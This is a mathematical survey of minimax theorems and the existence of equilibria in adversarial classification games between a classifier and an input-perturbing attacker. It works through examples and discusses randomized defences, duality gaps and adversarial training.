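# Minimax theorems and the existence of equilibria in adversarial classification games

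## The game between a classifier and an attacker

An adversarial classification game has two players, a defender and an attacker. The defender chooses a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to every input. The attacker may alter each input slightly before it reaches the classifier. The defender tries to minimize errors and the attacker tries to maximize them, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's loss equals the other's gain.

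The game models a weakness of neural networks. A trained network can mislabel an image after a change that no person would notice, and researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Stronger attacks later defeated many proposed defences, which led theorists to ask whether any defence could withstand all attacks. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) framed this as a question about equilibrium, asking whether there is a classifier and an attack such that neither player would want to change their choice. The answer depends on which classifiers and attacks the players may choose from, as does whether it matters who chooses first.

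### Budget, loss and adversarial risk

Let the data be pairs $(x,y)$ of an input and its correct label, drawn from a distribution $P$. The attacker may replace $x$ with any $x'$ within distance $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget, but cannot change the label. For small colour images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a common budget lets each value change by up to 8/255.

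The defender's loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. With two labels, $-1$ and $+1$, it is convenient to write a classifier as a real-valued function $f$ whose sign is the answer. Then

$$\ell(f,(x,y)) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y f(x)\le 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A score of exactly zero therefore counts as an error whatever the label. The average of this loss over unaltered data is the clean risk. The adversarial risk is the average when every input gives way to the worst point within the budget:

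$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(f,(x',y))\Big].$$

Because the label stays with the original input, a classifier that makes no errors on clean data can still have a high adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, note that an adversarial risk of zero requires the two classes to lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. When they lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearer class never errs under attack, so the game is interesting when the classes are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

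Definitions of adversarial risk vary, and they are not always equivalent. Some let the attacker choose where to move each point, while others let the attacker choose a whole new distribution of the data. Pydi and Jog showed that, for two classes in ordinary Euclidean space, the two kinds of definition agree for every classifier whose decision region (the set of inputs that it labels $+1$) is measurable, meaning that probabilities can be assigned to it. This report can therefore use either kind.

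So far the defender has played a pure strategy, a single deterministic classifier. They may also play a mixed strategy, or mixture: a probability distribution $\mu$ over classifiers, from which they draw a fresh classifier for each input. The attacker knows $\mu$ but not the draw. The adversarial risk of a mixture is

$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu}\,\ell(f,(x',y))\Big].$$

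The order of the supremum and the expectation over $f$ matters a great deal. The attacker must pick one $x'$ before the classifier is drawn, so they maximize the probability of an error. If they knew the draw, the supremum would move inside the expectation, and the mixture's risk would be the average of its members' adversarial risks. That average is never below the risk of the best member, so randomizing would not help. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) tests mixtures of neural networks against an attacker who also doesn't know the draw, and who follows the gradient of the loss averaged over the networks according to the mixture's weights.

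A mixture is one way to build a probabilistic classifier, which assigns each input a probability for every label and then samples a label from those probabilities. The definition in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) includes deterministic classifiers as the case where one label has probability 1. Another way is to add random noise to the input, although Pinot and colleagues point out that this amounts to an infinite mixture of perturbed classifiers.

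### Who commits first

To compare the two orders of play it helps to describe an attack by its result. Moving the inputs turns $P$ into a new distribution $Q$. Write $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ for the set of all distributions that the attacker can reach when no mass moves farther than $\varepsilon$ and every label stays put. For a mixture $\mu$ and a perturbed distribution $Q$, the payoff is the expected loss

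$$R(\mu,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell(f,(x,y)).$$

This description also allows the attacker to randomize, since $Q$ may send half of the mass at a point to one destination and half to another. Randomizing does not help the attacker against a fixed classifier. Meunier and colleagues prove that the supremum of $R(\mu,Q)$ over $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ equals $R_\varepsilon(\mu)$, and that an attack with a single destination for each data point attains it.

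In the min-max order, the defender commits first to a mixture $\mu$, and the attacker replies with the worst perturbed distribution $Q$. The defender expects this reply and so picks the mixture with the lowest adversarial risk, which gives $\inf_\mu\sup_Q R(\mu,Q)$. In the max-min order, the attacker commits first to $Q$, and the defender replies with the classifier that does best on it, which gives $\sup_Q\inf_\mu R(\mu,Q)$. Pinot and colleagues interpret this second problem as the search for an attack on an unknown classifier. This interpretation connects it to the transferable attacks of the practical literature, which work on many models at once.

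Moving second can never hurt. For any particular $\mu_0$ and $Q_0$,

$$\inf_{\mu}R(\mu,Q_0)\;\le\;R(\mu_0,Q_0)\;\le\;\sup_{Q}R(\mu_0,Q).$$

The left end does not involve $\mu_0$ and the right end does not involve $Q_0$, so the inequality still holds after taking a supremum over $Q_0$ on the left and an infimum over $\mu_0$ on the right. Hence max-min ≤ min-max, and the difference between them is the duality gap. When the gap is zero, the common number is the value of the game, and the order of play does not affect what the players can guarantee. Minimax theorems give conditions for this and are still used in proofs. For example, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) uses Ky Fan's minimax theorem to swap a minimum and a maximum.

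A defender who moves second has no use for randomness. On a fixed $Q$, a mixture's risk is a weighted average of its members' risks, so some single classifier does at least as well. The max-min value is therefore the same whether or not the defender may mix, and only the min-max value can change:

$$\text{max-min}\;\le\;\text{min-max over mixtures}\;\le\;\text{min-max over single classifiers}.$$

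A best response is a player's best choice against a fixed choice of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair $(\mu^*,Q^*)$ in which each strategy is a best response to the other. The equilibrium is pure when $\mu^*$ is a single classifier and mixed when $\mu^*$ is a mixture of several. "Pure" here describes only the defender's strategy, since $Q^*$ may split the mass at a point. If an equilibrium exists, the gap between min-max and max-min is zero, because the worst attack on $\mu^*$ and the best reply to $Q^*$ both yield $R(\mu^*,Q^*)$.

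The converse can fail, because the gap can be zero even when no mixture attains the infimum of the risk. Mixtures may come arbitrarily close to it without reaching it. In such cases, one can instead look for a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than $\delta$ by deviating alone. Meunier and colleagues prove that their game has one for every $\delta>0$, under conditions given in a later section.

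### Three points on a line

Meunier and colleagues motivate mixing with an example small enough to solve by hand. Class $-1$ sits at 0 with mass 1/2. Class $+1$ sits at $-1$ and at $1$, with mass 1/4 at each. The budget is $\varepsilon=1$, and the defender has two classifiers:

$$f_1(x)=-x-\tfrac12,\qquad f_2(x)=x-\tfrac12.$$

The classifier $f_1$ outputs $+1$ to the left of $-1/2$, and $f_2$ outputs $+1$ to the right of $1/2$. On clean data, $f_1$ classifies the points at $-1$ and $0$ correctly and the point at $1$ incorrectly, so its clean risk is $1/4$. By symmetry, $f_2$ also has clean risk $1/4$.

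The attacker can respond to $f_1$ by moving the class $-1$ mass from 0 to $-1$, where $f_1$ predicts $+1$, and the class $+1$ mass from $-1$ to 0, where $f_1$ predicts $-1$. Since $f_1$ already misclassified the point at 1, it now misclassifies every input, and its adversarial risk is 1. The mirror image of this attack also gives $f_2$ an adversarial risk of 1.

Suppose instead that the defender plays $f_1$ with probability $p$ and $f_2$ otherwise. The attacker can still move both $+1$ points to 0, where both classifiers answer $-1$, and this costs the defender 1/2. The class $-1$ mass at 0 is harder to attack. A move to $-1$ fools only $f_1$, a move to $1$ fools only $f_2$, and no point within reach fools both. The attacker takes the likelier of the two, so

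$$R_\varepsilon(p)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\max(p,\,1-p).$$

The even mixture, $p=1/2$, is the best and has adversarial risk 3/4.

If the attacker commits first and must send all the mass at 0 to one place, say to 1, the defender replies with $f_1$ and has an error of only 1/2. An attacker who can randomize does better by moving both $+1$ points to 0 and splitting the mass originally at 0 evenly between $-1$ and $1$. On this distribution $f_1$ errs on all of class $+1$ (mass 1/2) and on the half of class $-1$ that moved to $-1$ (mass 1/4), for a total error of 3/4. The error is the same for $f_2$ and for any mixture of the two. The attacker can therefore guarantee 3/4, and the defender's even mixture keeps the error to at most 3/4, so the value of the game is 3/4 and the two strategies form a mixed equilibrium. If the defender can use only single classifiers, the min-max is 1 and the max-min is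 3/4, which gives a duality gap of 1/4.

A deterministic defence can be optimal in a two-class problem. Suppose the defender can also use a third classifier, which always answers $-1$. It errs on all of class $+1$ and never on class $-1$, wherever the attacker moves the points, so its adversarial risk is 1/2, which is lower than that of the even mixture. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can move both $+1$ points to 0 and leave class $-1$ where it is. All the data then sit at 0, half with each label, and a classifier that answers $+1$ there with probability $q$ errs with probability $\tfrac12(1-q)+\tfrac12 q=\tfrac12$. The enlarged game therefore has value 1/2 and a pure equilibrium.

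| Defender's choice | Clean risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ alone | 1/4 | 1 |
| $f_2$ alone | 1/4 | 1 |
| Even mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Always $-1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A defender would arrive at the added classifier by averaging the two scores instead of drawing one classifier at random, since $\tfrac12(f_1(x)+f_2(x))$ is $-\tfrac12$ for every $x$. Its clean risk is twice that of the others, but the game as defined counts only adversarial risk.

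Whether mixing helps thus depends on the hypothesis set, the collection of classifiers from which the defender may choose. Mixing lowers the risk from 1 to 3/4 when the defender has only $f_1$ and $f_2$, but it gains nothing when one more classifier is added. Pydi and Jog prove more generally that, for two classes in Euclidean space, a pure equilibrium exists if the defender may use any measurable decision region. The example of Meunier and colleagues is sound, but it assumes a restricted defender. Real defenders are also restricted to the networks they can build and train, and the case for mixing has to be made for those sets of networks.

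### What the gap means for training

Adversarial training, the standard defence, is an attempt to solve the min-max problem. The trainer computes an attack on the current network, updates the network on the altered inputs, and repeats. In practice, the trainer approximates the supremum with a gradient search and replaces the count of errors with a smoother surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy.

When there is no pure equilibrium, retraining against the current attack can cycle, as the three points show. Suppose the trainer starts with $f_1$, and the attacker moves the mass at 0 to $-1$ and both $+1$ points to 0. On these data $f_2$ has risk 1/2 and $f_1$ has risk 1, so a trainer who picks the better classifier switches to $f_2$. The attacker then moves the mass at 0 to the right instead, and the trainer switches back. Each switch appears to reduce the risk from 1 to 1/2, but the adversarial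 risk of the classifier in use stays at 1. Pinot and colleagues make the same criticism of adversarial training in general. They prove it for a game in which the attacker also incurs a small penalty for moving points. That game has no pure equilibrium, so every retrained classifier faces a new optimal attack.

A defender who deploys a fixed model moves first, and the duality gap measures how much higher the adversarial risk is than if the attacker had moved first. When only $f_1$ and $f_2$ are available and the defender can't mix them, the difference is a quarter of all inputs. If the gap is zero, the defender could publish the strategy, though not the individual draws, without increasing the risk. Even when the gap is positive, the max-min value is a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every classifier in the hypothesis set, mixed or not.

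However, solving the attacker's problem does not by itself produce a good defence. In the enlarged example, the attacker's optimal distribution puts all the data at 0, where all three classifiers have risk 1/2. So $f_1$ is a best response to the optimal attack, but its adversarial risk is 1. A defender who trained only on the worst-case distribution could end up with $f_1$ as easily as with the classifier that always outputs $-1$.

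## When the order of play makes no difference: von Neumann, Sion and later theorems

In the three-point example, the duality gap of 1/4 closed once the defender could mix two classifiers. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing closes the gap in every zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many choices. According to *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, the mathematician Émile Borel had suspected that games might lack a value even with mixing, which von Neumann's proof ruled out for finite games. In infinite games, a gap can remain even with mixing. Adversarial classification is usually infinite, because an attacker can move an input in infinitely many ways and a defender can choose from infinitely many classifiers.

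### Finite games

Suppose that the defender has $m$ classifiers and the attacker has $n$ attacks, and let $a_{ij}$ be the expected loss of classifier $i$ under attack $j$. If the defender plays classifier $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the attacker plays attack $j$ with probability $q_j$, the expected loss is $p^{\top}Aq=\sum_{i,j}p_i a_{ij}q_j$. Von Neumann's theorem is that, for every matrix $A$,

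$$\min_{p}\max_{q}\,p^{\top}Aq=\max_{q}\min_{p}\,p^{\top}Aq.$$

Take these error rates as an example:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Without mixing, a defender who commits first does best with classifier 2 and has an error of 0.5. An attacker who commits first does best with attack 2 and achieves an error of only 0.2. If the defender instead plays classifier 1 with probability $p$, the error is $0.5-0.4p$ under attack 1 and $0.2+0.4p$ under attack 2. The larger of these is smallest where they are equal, at $p=3/8$, which gives an error of 0.35. The attacker can guarantee the same error by playing each attack half the time, since both classifiers then err with probability 0.35. The value of the game is therefore 0.35.

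The general proof uses a separating hyperplane. Let $v$ be the min-max value, and represent each mixture $p$ by the vector $u=p^{\top}A$ of its losses under the $n$ attacks. These vectors form a convex set $C$. Let $D$ be the set of all vectors whose entries are all below $v$. It is also convex, and it has no point in common with $C$, because a mixture whose losses were all below $v$ would do better than the min-max value. Two disjoint convex sets in Euclidean space always have a hyperplane between them, so there are a non-zero vector $q$ and a number $c$ such that

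$$q\cdot z\;\le\;c\;\le\;q\cdot u\qquad\text{for all } z\in D,\;u\in C.$$

No entry of $q$ can be negative, because the entries of $z$ can be arbitrarily far below zero and a negative $q_j$ would then push $q\cdot z$ above $c$. Dividing $q$ by the sum of its entries then turns it into a mixture of attacks. Since $D$ contains points arbitrarily close to $(v,\dots,v)$, we have $c\ge v$. Every mixture of classifiers therefore loses at least $v$ against $q$, so the max-min value is at least $v$, and it can never exceed $v$.

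In the example, $C$ is the segment from $(0.1,\,0.6)$ to $(0.5,\,0.2)$, and $D$ is the region below and to the left of $(0.35,\,0.35)$. The line $z_1+z_2=0.7$ separates them, and its equal coefficients give the attacker's even mixture.

Linear programming gives another proof. The defender minimizes $v$ subject to $(p^{\top}A)_j\le v$ for every attack $j$, and the attacker's problem is the dual of this programme. The two problems have equal optimal values by the duality theorem, and standard solvers find both players' strategies.

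### Sion's theorem

For infinite games, let the minimizer choose $x$ from a set $X$ and the maximizer choose $y$ from a set $Y$, with payoff $F(x,y)$ from the minimizer to the maximizer. The elements of $X$ and $Y$ may be single choices or mixtures. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, gave the result that later authors cite most often for such games. Let $X$ and $Y$ be convex sets, each in some linear topological space, and let $X$ be compact. Suppose that

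- for each $y$, $F(x,y)$ is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in $x$;
- for each $x$, $F(x,y)$ is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in $y$.

Then

$$\min_{x\in X}\sup_{y\in Y}F(x,y)=\sup_{y\in Y}\min_{x\in X}F(x,y).$$

A linear topological space is a vector space with a notion of convergence under which addition and scaling are continuous, such as Euclidean space or a space of functions. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. It is compact if every collection of open sets that covers it has a finite subcollection that also covers it. In Euclidean space the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones, but in infinite-dimensional spaces a set can be closed and bounded without being compact.

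The conditions on $F$ concern its sublevel sets, $\{x: F(x,y)\le c\}$. The payoff is quasi-convex in $x$ if these sets are convex for every $c$, which means that no point on a segment has a higher payoff than both ends. Every convex function is quasi-convex, but some quasi-convex functions, such as $\sqrt{|x|}$, are not convex. The payoff is lower semicontinuous in $x$ if these sets are closed for every $c$. The payoff can then drop at a limit point but not jump up. Quasi-concavity and upper semicontinuity are defined in the same way, with $\ge$ in place of $\le$.

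Accounts differ on how much of this von Neumann had already proved. Sion credits him with the theorem for payoffs that are linear in each variable, but in *Minimax Theorems for Interval Spaces*, Kindler and Trost (1989) credit him with a version for continuous payoffs that are quasi-convex in one variable and quasi-concave in the other.

Sion's proof used a theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz about coverings of a simplex. *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (Komiya, 1988) gives an argument that needs only the fact that a line segment is connected, meaning that it cannot be split into two disjoint, non-empty closed sets. For each number $\alpha$ below the min-max value, it is enough to find a single $y_0$ with $F(x,y_0)>\alpha$ for every $x$, because the max-min value is then at least $\alpha$.

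Compactness first reduces the maximizer's infinitely many strategies to finitely many. For each $y$, the set of $x$ with $F(x,y)\le\alpha$ is closed. No $x$ belongs to all these sets, since otherwise the minimizer could play it and keep the payoff at or below $\alpha$. Because the minimizer's strategy set is compact, there are finitely many strategies $y_1,\dots,y_n$ whose sets have no common point. Every $x$ therefore has a payoff above $\alpha$ against at least one of these strategies.

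The next step replaces two strategies with one. Suppose, for contradiction, that $n=2$ and that for every $z$ on the segment from $y_1$ to $y_2$ some $x$ has $F(x,z)\le\alpha$. Choose $\beta>\alpha$ small enough that every $x$ still has a payoff above $\beta$ against $y_1$ or $y_2$, and write $B_z=\{x:F(x,z)\le\beta\}$. The sets $B_{y_1}$ and $B_{y_2}$ are closed and disjoint. Because $F$ is quasi-concave in $y$, every $B_z$ lies in their union. Because $F$ is quasi-convex in $x$, each $B_z$ is convex and therefore connected, so it lies entirely in $B_{y_1}$ or in $B_{y_2}$. This divides the points of the segment into two groups, one containing $y_1$ and the other containing $y_2$. Both groups are closed because $F$ is upper semicontinuous in $y$, which is impossible because the segment is connected. Some $z$ on the segment therefore satisfies $F(x,z)>\alpha$ for every $x$, and induction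 extends the result from two strategies to $n$.

### Mixed strategies over infinite sets

Fan, in *Minimax Theorems*, a note from December 1952, had already dispensed with linear spaces. Fan replaced the convexity of $X$ with the requirement that any two strategies $x_1,x_2$ and any weight $w$ between 0 and 1 have a substitute $x_0$ with

$$F(x_0,y)\le wF(x_1,y)+(1-w)F(x_2,y)\qquad\text{for every } y,$$

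and imposed the mirror condition on the maximizer. If $X$ is also compact and $F$ is lower semicontinuous in $x$, the min-max and max-min values are equal. The set $Y$ needs no topology at all, and the payoff need not be continuous in $y$. Fan's theorem is not a special case of Sion's, because, as Sion points out, neither author's convexity condition implies the other.

A player who can mix meets Fan's requirement automatically, since the mixture of $x_1$ and $x_2$ with weights $w$ and $1-w$ is a substitute. If both players can mix, compactness and semicontinuity on either player's side are enough for the order of play to make no difference. For example, if the attacker's set is compact and the expected loss is upper semicontinuous in the attack, the defender may mix over any collection of classifiers.

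Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, showed that an infinite game has a full equilibrium in mixed strategies if both players choose from compact Hausdorff spaces (spaces in which any two points have disjoint neighbourhoods) and the payoff is continuous. Glicksberg derived this from a fixed-point theorem, which also covers games with more than two players and non-zero-sum payoffs.

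For zero-sum games, the result also follows from Sion's theorem. Here, a sequence of probability distributions converges if the average of every continuous function converges. Under this definition, the distributions on a compact space form a compact convex set, even if the space has no convex structure. The expected payoff is linear in each player's distribution, and continuous because $F$ is.

The payoff in a classification game is a count of errors, which jumps from 0 to 1. RAND's *Minimax Theorem for Upper and Lower Semicontinuous Payoffs* covers some payoffs of this kind, because it requires only that the payoff be upper or lower semicontinuous on compact metric spaces. If a classifier's score varies continuously with the input and a score of exactly zero counts as an error, the inputs on which it errs, $\{x: yf(x)\le 0\}$, form a closed set, and the loss is upper semicontinuous. If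 a score of zero counted as correct, the set would be open, and an attacker might be able to approach an error without reaching it.

### Games in which the order still matters

Each hypothesis rules out a particular kind of failure. Let both players choose numbers in $[0,2\pi]$, with payoff $\sin(x+y)$. Both sets are convex and compact and the payoff is continuous, but it is not quasi-convex in $x$. When $y=0$, for instance, it is 0 at $x=0$ and $x=\pi$ but positive in between. The player who moves second can bring the payoff to any value from $-1$ to 1, so the maximizer can obtain 1 by moving second and the minimizer can obtain $-1$. The duality gap is therefore 2, the largest possible for this payoff. Mixed strategies remove the gap, because either player can make the expected payoff 0 by drawing a number uniformly, whatever the opponent does.

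The sets must also be convex. *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (Calder, 2025) gives an example with the payoff $xy$, where the minimizer chooses $x$ from $[-1,1]$ and the maximizer chooses $y$ from the two points $-1$ and $1$. If the maximizer commits first, the payoff is $-1$, because the minimizer answers with the opposite sign. If the minimizer commits first, it plays 0 and the payoff is 0. The payoff is linear in each variable, so the gap of 1 arises entirely because the maximizer's set is not convex. The set of functions that a neural network of fixed size can compute is also generally non-convex, which is one reason these theorems do not apply directly to a single network.

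Mixing does not, however, make up for a lack of compactness. In a game due to the statistician Abraham Wald, each player names a positive integer and the larger integer wins. *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (Holzman, 2023) analyzes a version in which the maximizer wins ties and the payoff is the maximizer's probability of winning. Any distribution on the integers puts almost all its weight below some number, so an opponent who knows the distribution can name that number and almost always win. The max-min value is therefore 0 and the min-max value is 1, even with mixed strategies. If one player could not go above 100, the other would always name 101, and the order of play would no longer matter.

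This game can arise in classification. Suppose that classifier $t$ answers $+1$ for integers at or above $t$ and $-1$ for those below, and that the attacker may present any positive integer with the correct label $-1$. The classifier errs exactly when the attacker's integer is at least $t$. A finite budget $\varepsilon$ prevents the attacker from choosing arbitrarily large integers, because the points within distance $\varepsilon$ of an input in Euclidean space form a compact set.

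A subgame is a game obtained by deleting some of the players' strategies. Holzman also proved that, for a game in which every outcome is a win or a loss, the min-max and max-min values are equal in the game and in all its subgames if and only if no subgame is a copy of the larger-number game. Hanneke, Livni and Moran had proved this earlier for games of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of the complexity of a set of classifiers.

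Sion showed with an example on $[0,1]$ that his theorem also needs semicontinuity. The payoff is 0 if the maximizer chooses a number below 1/2 and the minimizer chooses 0, or if the maximizer chooses 1/2 or more and the minimizer chooses 1. Otherwise it is 1. The payoff satisfies every other condition of the theorem, but the value is 0 when the minimizer moves second and 1 when the maximizer does. If the players could mix, both values would be 1/2. The minimizer could hold the payoff to 1/2 by playing 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the maximizer could guarantee 1/2 by playing a number below 1/2 and a number above it with equal probability.

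In a 1957 paper with Philip Wolfe, Sion described a game on compact sets that has no value even when both players mix. Each player chooses a number in $[0,1]$, and the payoff is

$$F(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x<y \text{ or } x>y+\tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{if } x=y \text{ or } x=y+\tfrac12,\\ -1 & \text{if } y<x<y+\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

The minimizer wants to choose a larger number than the maximizer, but by no more than 1/2. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) restates the result that the max-min value is 1/3 and the min-max value is 3/7. The maximizer guarantees 1/3 by playing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. The minimizer holds the payoff to 3/7 by playing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

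A maximizer who commits first cannot do better than 1/3. If their distribution puts at most 1/3 of its weight below 1/2, the minimizer replies with $x=1$ and loses only when $y<1/2$, so the expected payoff is at most 1/3. If it puts more than 1/3 there, the minimizer chooses a number just below 1/2 that exceeds the maximizer's with probability greater than 1/3. The minimizer wins 1 with that probability and loses at most 1 otherwise, so the expected payoff is below 1/3.

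If the minimizer commits first, the maximizer can always get at least 3/7. Let $d$ be the weight that the minimizer puts on $x=1$ and $a$ the weight below 1/2. If $d\le 4/7$, the maximizer replies with $y=1$ and gets $1-d$, which is at least 3/7. If $d>4/7$ and $a\le 1/7$, the maximizer replies with $y=0$ and gets at least $d-a$, which is more than 3/7. If $d>4/7$ and $a>1/7$, the maximizer chooses a number just below 1/2 and gets nearly $2a+2d-1$, which is also more than 3/7. In both orders of play, the second player gains by getting closer to 1/2 from below than the first player does, and there is no closest number for either player to choose.

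The failure depends on the payoff being 0 on the two lines $x=y$ and $x=y+\frac12$. If the payoff were $-1$ on both lines, it would be lower semicontinuous, and if it were 1 on both, it would be upper semicontinuous. In either case the game would have a value by the theorem in the RAND report. Aspect and Ewerhart found that the failure also depends on the position of the second line. If that line is moved to $x=y+\alpha$, the game has value 1/3 when $\alpha$ is between 1/2 and 1, and value 1/2 when $\alpha$ is between 1/3 and 1/2.

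Restricting both players to a fine grid guarantees a value, because every finite game has one, but that value can depend on the grid. Aspect and Ewerhart found that it is 2/5 on grids that divide $[0,1]$ into an even number of steps (at least four) and 3/7 on grids with an odd number of steps (at least five), however fine the grid. Small adjustments to the payoff, which vanish as the grid gets finer, can change the latter value to 2/5, 1/3 or 1/2. Since 1/2 exceeds even the min-max value of the infinite game, the grid value does not reliably bound either the max-min or the min-max value. For a continuous payoff on the unit square, the discrepancy disappears as the grid gets finer, so it is worth checking the payoff for discontinuities before approximating an infinite game by a finite one.

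### Equality without an optimal strategy

A game's two values can be equal even when one player has no optimal strategy. Suppose the minimizer has only one choice, and the maximizer names a number in $[0,1)$ and receives it. Sion's conditions all hold and the value is 1, but every number the maximizer can name is less than 1.

Sion's theorem does guarantee an optimal strategy for the player with the compact set. For each $x$, consider the worst payoff $\sup_y F(x,y)$. As a supremum of lower semicontinuous functions it is itself lower semicontinuous, and such a function always has a minimum on a compact set. The same argument applies to the maximizer if $Y$ is compact. Here is what each theorem provides:

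| Theorem | Strategy sets | Payoff | Optimal strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | Mixtures of finitely many choices | Any | Both players |
| Sion | Convex, minimizer's also compact | Quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in $x$, quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in $y$ | Minimizer |
| Fan | Minimizer's compact, maximizer's arbitrary | Satisfies Fan's convexity conditions, lower semicontinuous in $x$ | Minimizer |
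| Glicksberg | Mixtures over compact Hausdorff spaces | Continuous | Both players |
| RAND report | Mixtures over compact metric spaces | Upper semicontinuous | Maximizer |
| RAND report | Mixtures over compact metric spaces | Lower semicontinuous | Minimizer |

If the loss is upper semicontinuous, the attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may not. For example, suppose the defender chooses $x$ from $[0,1]$ and the loss is $x$, except at $x=0$, where it is 1. This loss is upper semicontinuous and the value of the game is 0, but every pure or mixed strategy gives the defender a positive expected loss.

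Calder proves that a saddle point exists if and only if the two values are equal and both players have optimal strategies. If the values both equal $v$ but a player has no optimal strategy, approximate equilibria still exist. For any $\delta>0$, the minimizer has a strategy $x_\delta$ that keeps the payoff at most $v+\delta/2$ whatever the maximizer plays, and the maximizer has a strategy $y_\delta$ that keeps it at least $v-\delta/2$ whatever the minimizer plays. Together they form a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium.

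Conversely, a zero-sum game has a value if it has a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium for every $\delta>0$, because a game with a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium has a duality gap of at most $2\delta$. Aspect and Ewerhart credit Stef Tijs with the theorem that the two conditions are equivalent. The gap in the Sion–Wolfe game is $3/7-1/3=2/21$, so it has no $\delta$-approximate equilibrium with $\delta$ below $1/21$.

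### Wald's least favourable distribution

Wald brought the minimax equality into statistics. A statistician observes data whose distribution depends on an unknown state $\theta$ and must choose a decision rule $d$. The risk $r(d,\theta)$ is the expected loss of the rule when the true state is $\theta$, and the minimax risk is the lowest worst-case risk, $\inf_d\sup_\theta r(d,\theta)$. If $\theta$ instead had a known prior distribution $\pi$, the statistician would minimize the average risk. The lowest average risk is the Bayes risk under $\pi$. Wald's form of the equality is

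$$\inf_{d}\sup_{\theta}\,r(d,\theta)=\sup_{\pi}\inf_{d}\int r(d,\theta)\,d\pi(\theta).$$

A prior that attains the supremum on the right is a least favourable distribution. When one exists, the minimax risk equals the Bayes risk under it, so a statistician who guards against the worst state can do no better than one who knows that nature draws the state from this prior.

Fan's theorem gives sufficient conditions for the equality. Suppose the statistician can randomize among rules, the possible states form a compact metric space (such as a finite set), and the risk of each rule is bounded and upper semicontinuous in $\theta$. The set of priors is then compact, and the average risk is linear and upper semicontinuous on it. With the priors as the compact side, Fan's theorem gives both the equality and a least favourable distribution. It does not give a minimax rule, which requires some compactness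 among the rules as well. If neither side is compact, the equality can fail. In the larger-number game, for example, the minimax risk is 1, but the Bayes risk is 0 under every prior.

Adversarial classification has the same structure, with the attacker's perturbed distribution $Q$ replacing the prior. If the game has a value and the attacker has an optimal strategy $Q^*$, the lowest adversarial risk of any mixture of classifiers equals the ordinary error of the best classifier on $Q^*$. With two classes, $Q^*$ corresponds to a least favourable pair of class distributions, described later using optimal transport.

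A test with a single binary signal illustrates the equality. The signal is positive with probability 0.2 for class $-1$ and 0.6 for class $+1$. A rule that follows the signal errs with probability 0.2 on class $-1$ and 0.4 on class $+1$, so its worst-case risk is 0.4. A rule that always answers $+1$ has a worst-case risk of 1. But if the statistician follows the signal with probability 5/6 and otherwise answers $+1$, the error is 1/3 on both classes. The least favourable prior gives class $-1$ probability 1/3, and the Bayes risk under it is 1/3, so no rule can have a lower worst-case risk. Each of the two rules is optimal under this prior but not minimax by itself, just as $f_1$ was a best response to the optimal attack in the three-point example.

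## Which conditions fail when the classifier is a neural network

If there are finitely many possible inputs, there are finitely many classifiers, so von Neumann's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) works out such a game in full. With infinitely many inputs, the payoff has to satisfy further conditions. It satisfies them for linear classifiers when the attacker can randomize, but not for neural networks.

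### A finite detection game

In the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, a defender observes the behaviour of a user who may be honest or an attacker. The attacker chooses a behaviour $v$ from a finite set, receives a reward $R(v)$, and loses a fixed amount if the defender flags it. Honest users choose at random from a known distribution. The defender loses what the attacker gains and is also penalised for false alarms. Since the attacker keeps the reward even when caught, the model suits malicious apps that earn money before a store removes them, but not spam, which earns nothing if a filter blocks it.

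The game is not zero-sum, because false alarms hurt the defender without helping the attacker. The defender's loss from false alarms depends only on the classifier, so adding it to the attacker's payoff does not change which behaviour the attacker prefers. The modified game is zero-sum and has the same equilibria, so a linear programme can find them.

For example, suppose half of the apps submitted to a store are malicious. A mild malicious app earns the attacker 1, an aggressive one earns 2, and a ban lowers the attacker's payoff by 2. Among honest apps, 80% look mild and 20% look aggressive. The store's loss is the attacker's payoff plus the share of honest apps the store flags. No single classifier is part of an equilibrium. If the store flags only aggressive-looking apps, the attacker submits a mild one, and the store would do better to flag only mild-looking apps. The attacker would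 then submit an aggressive one.

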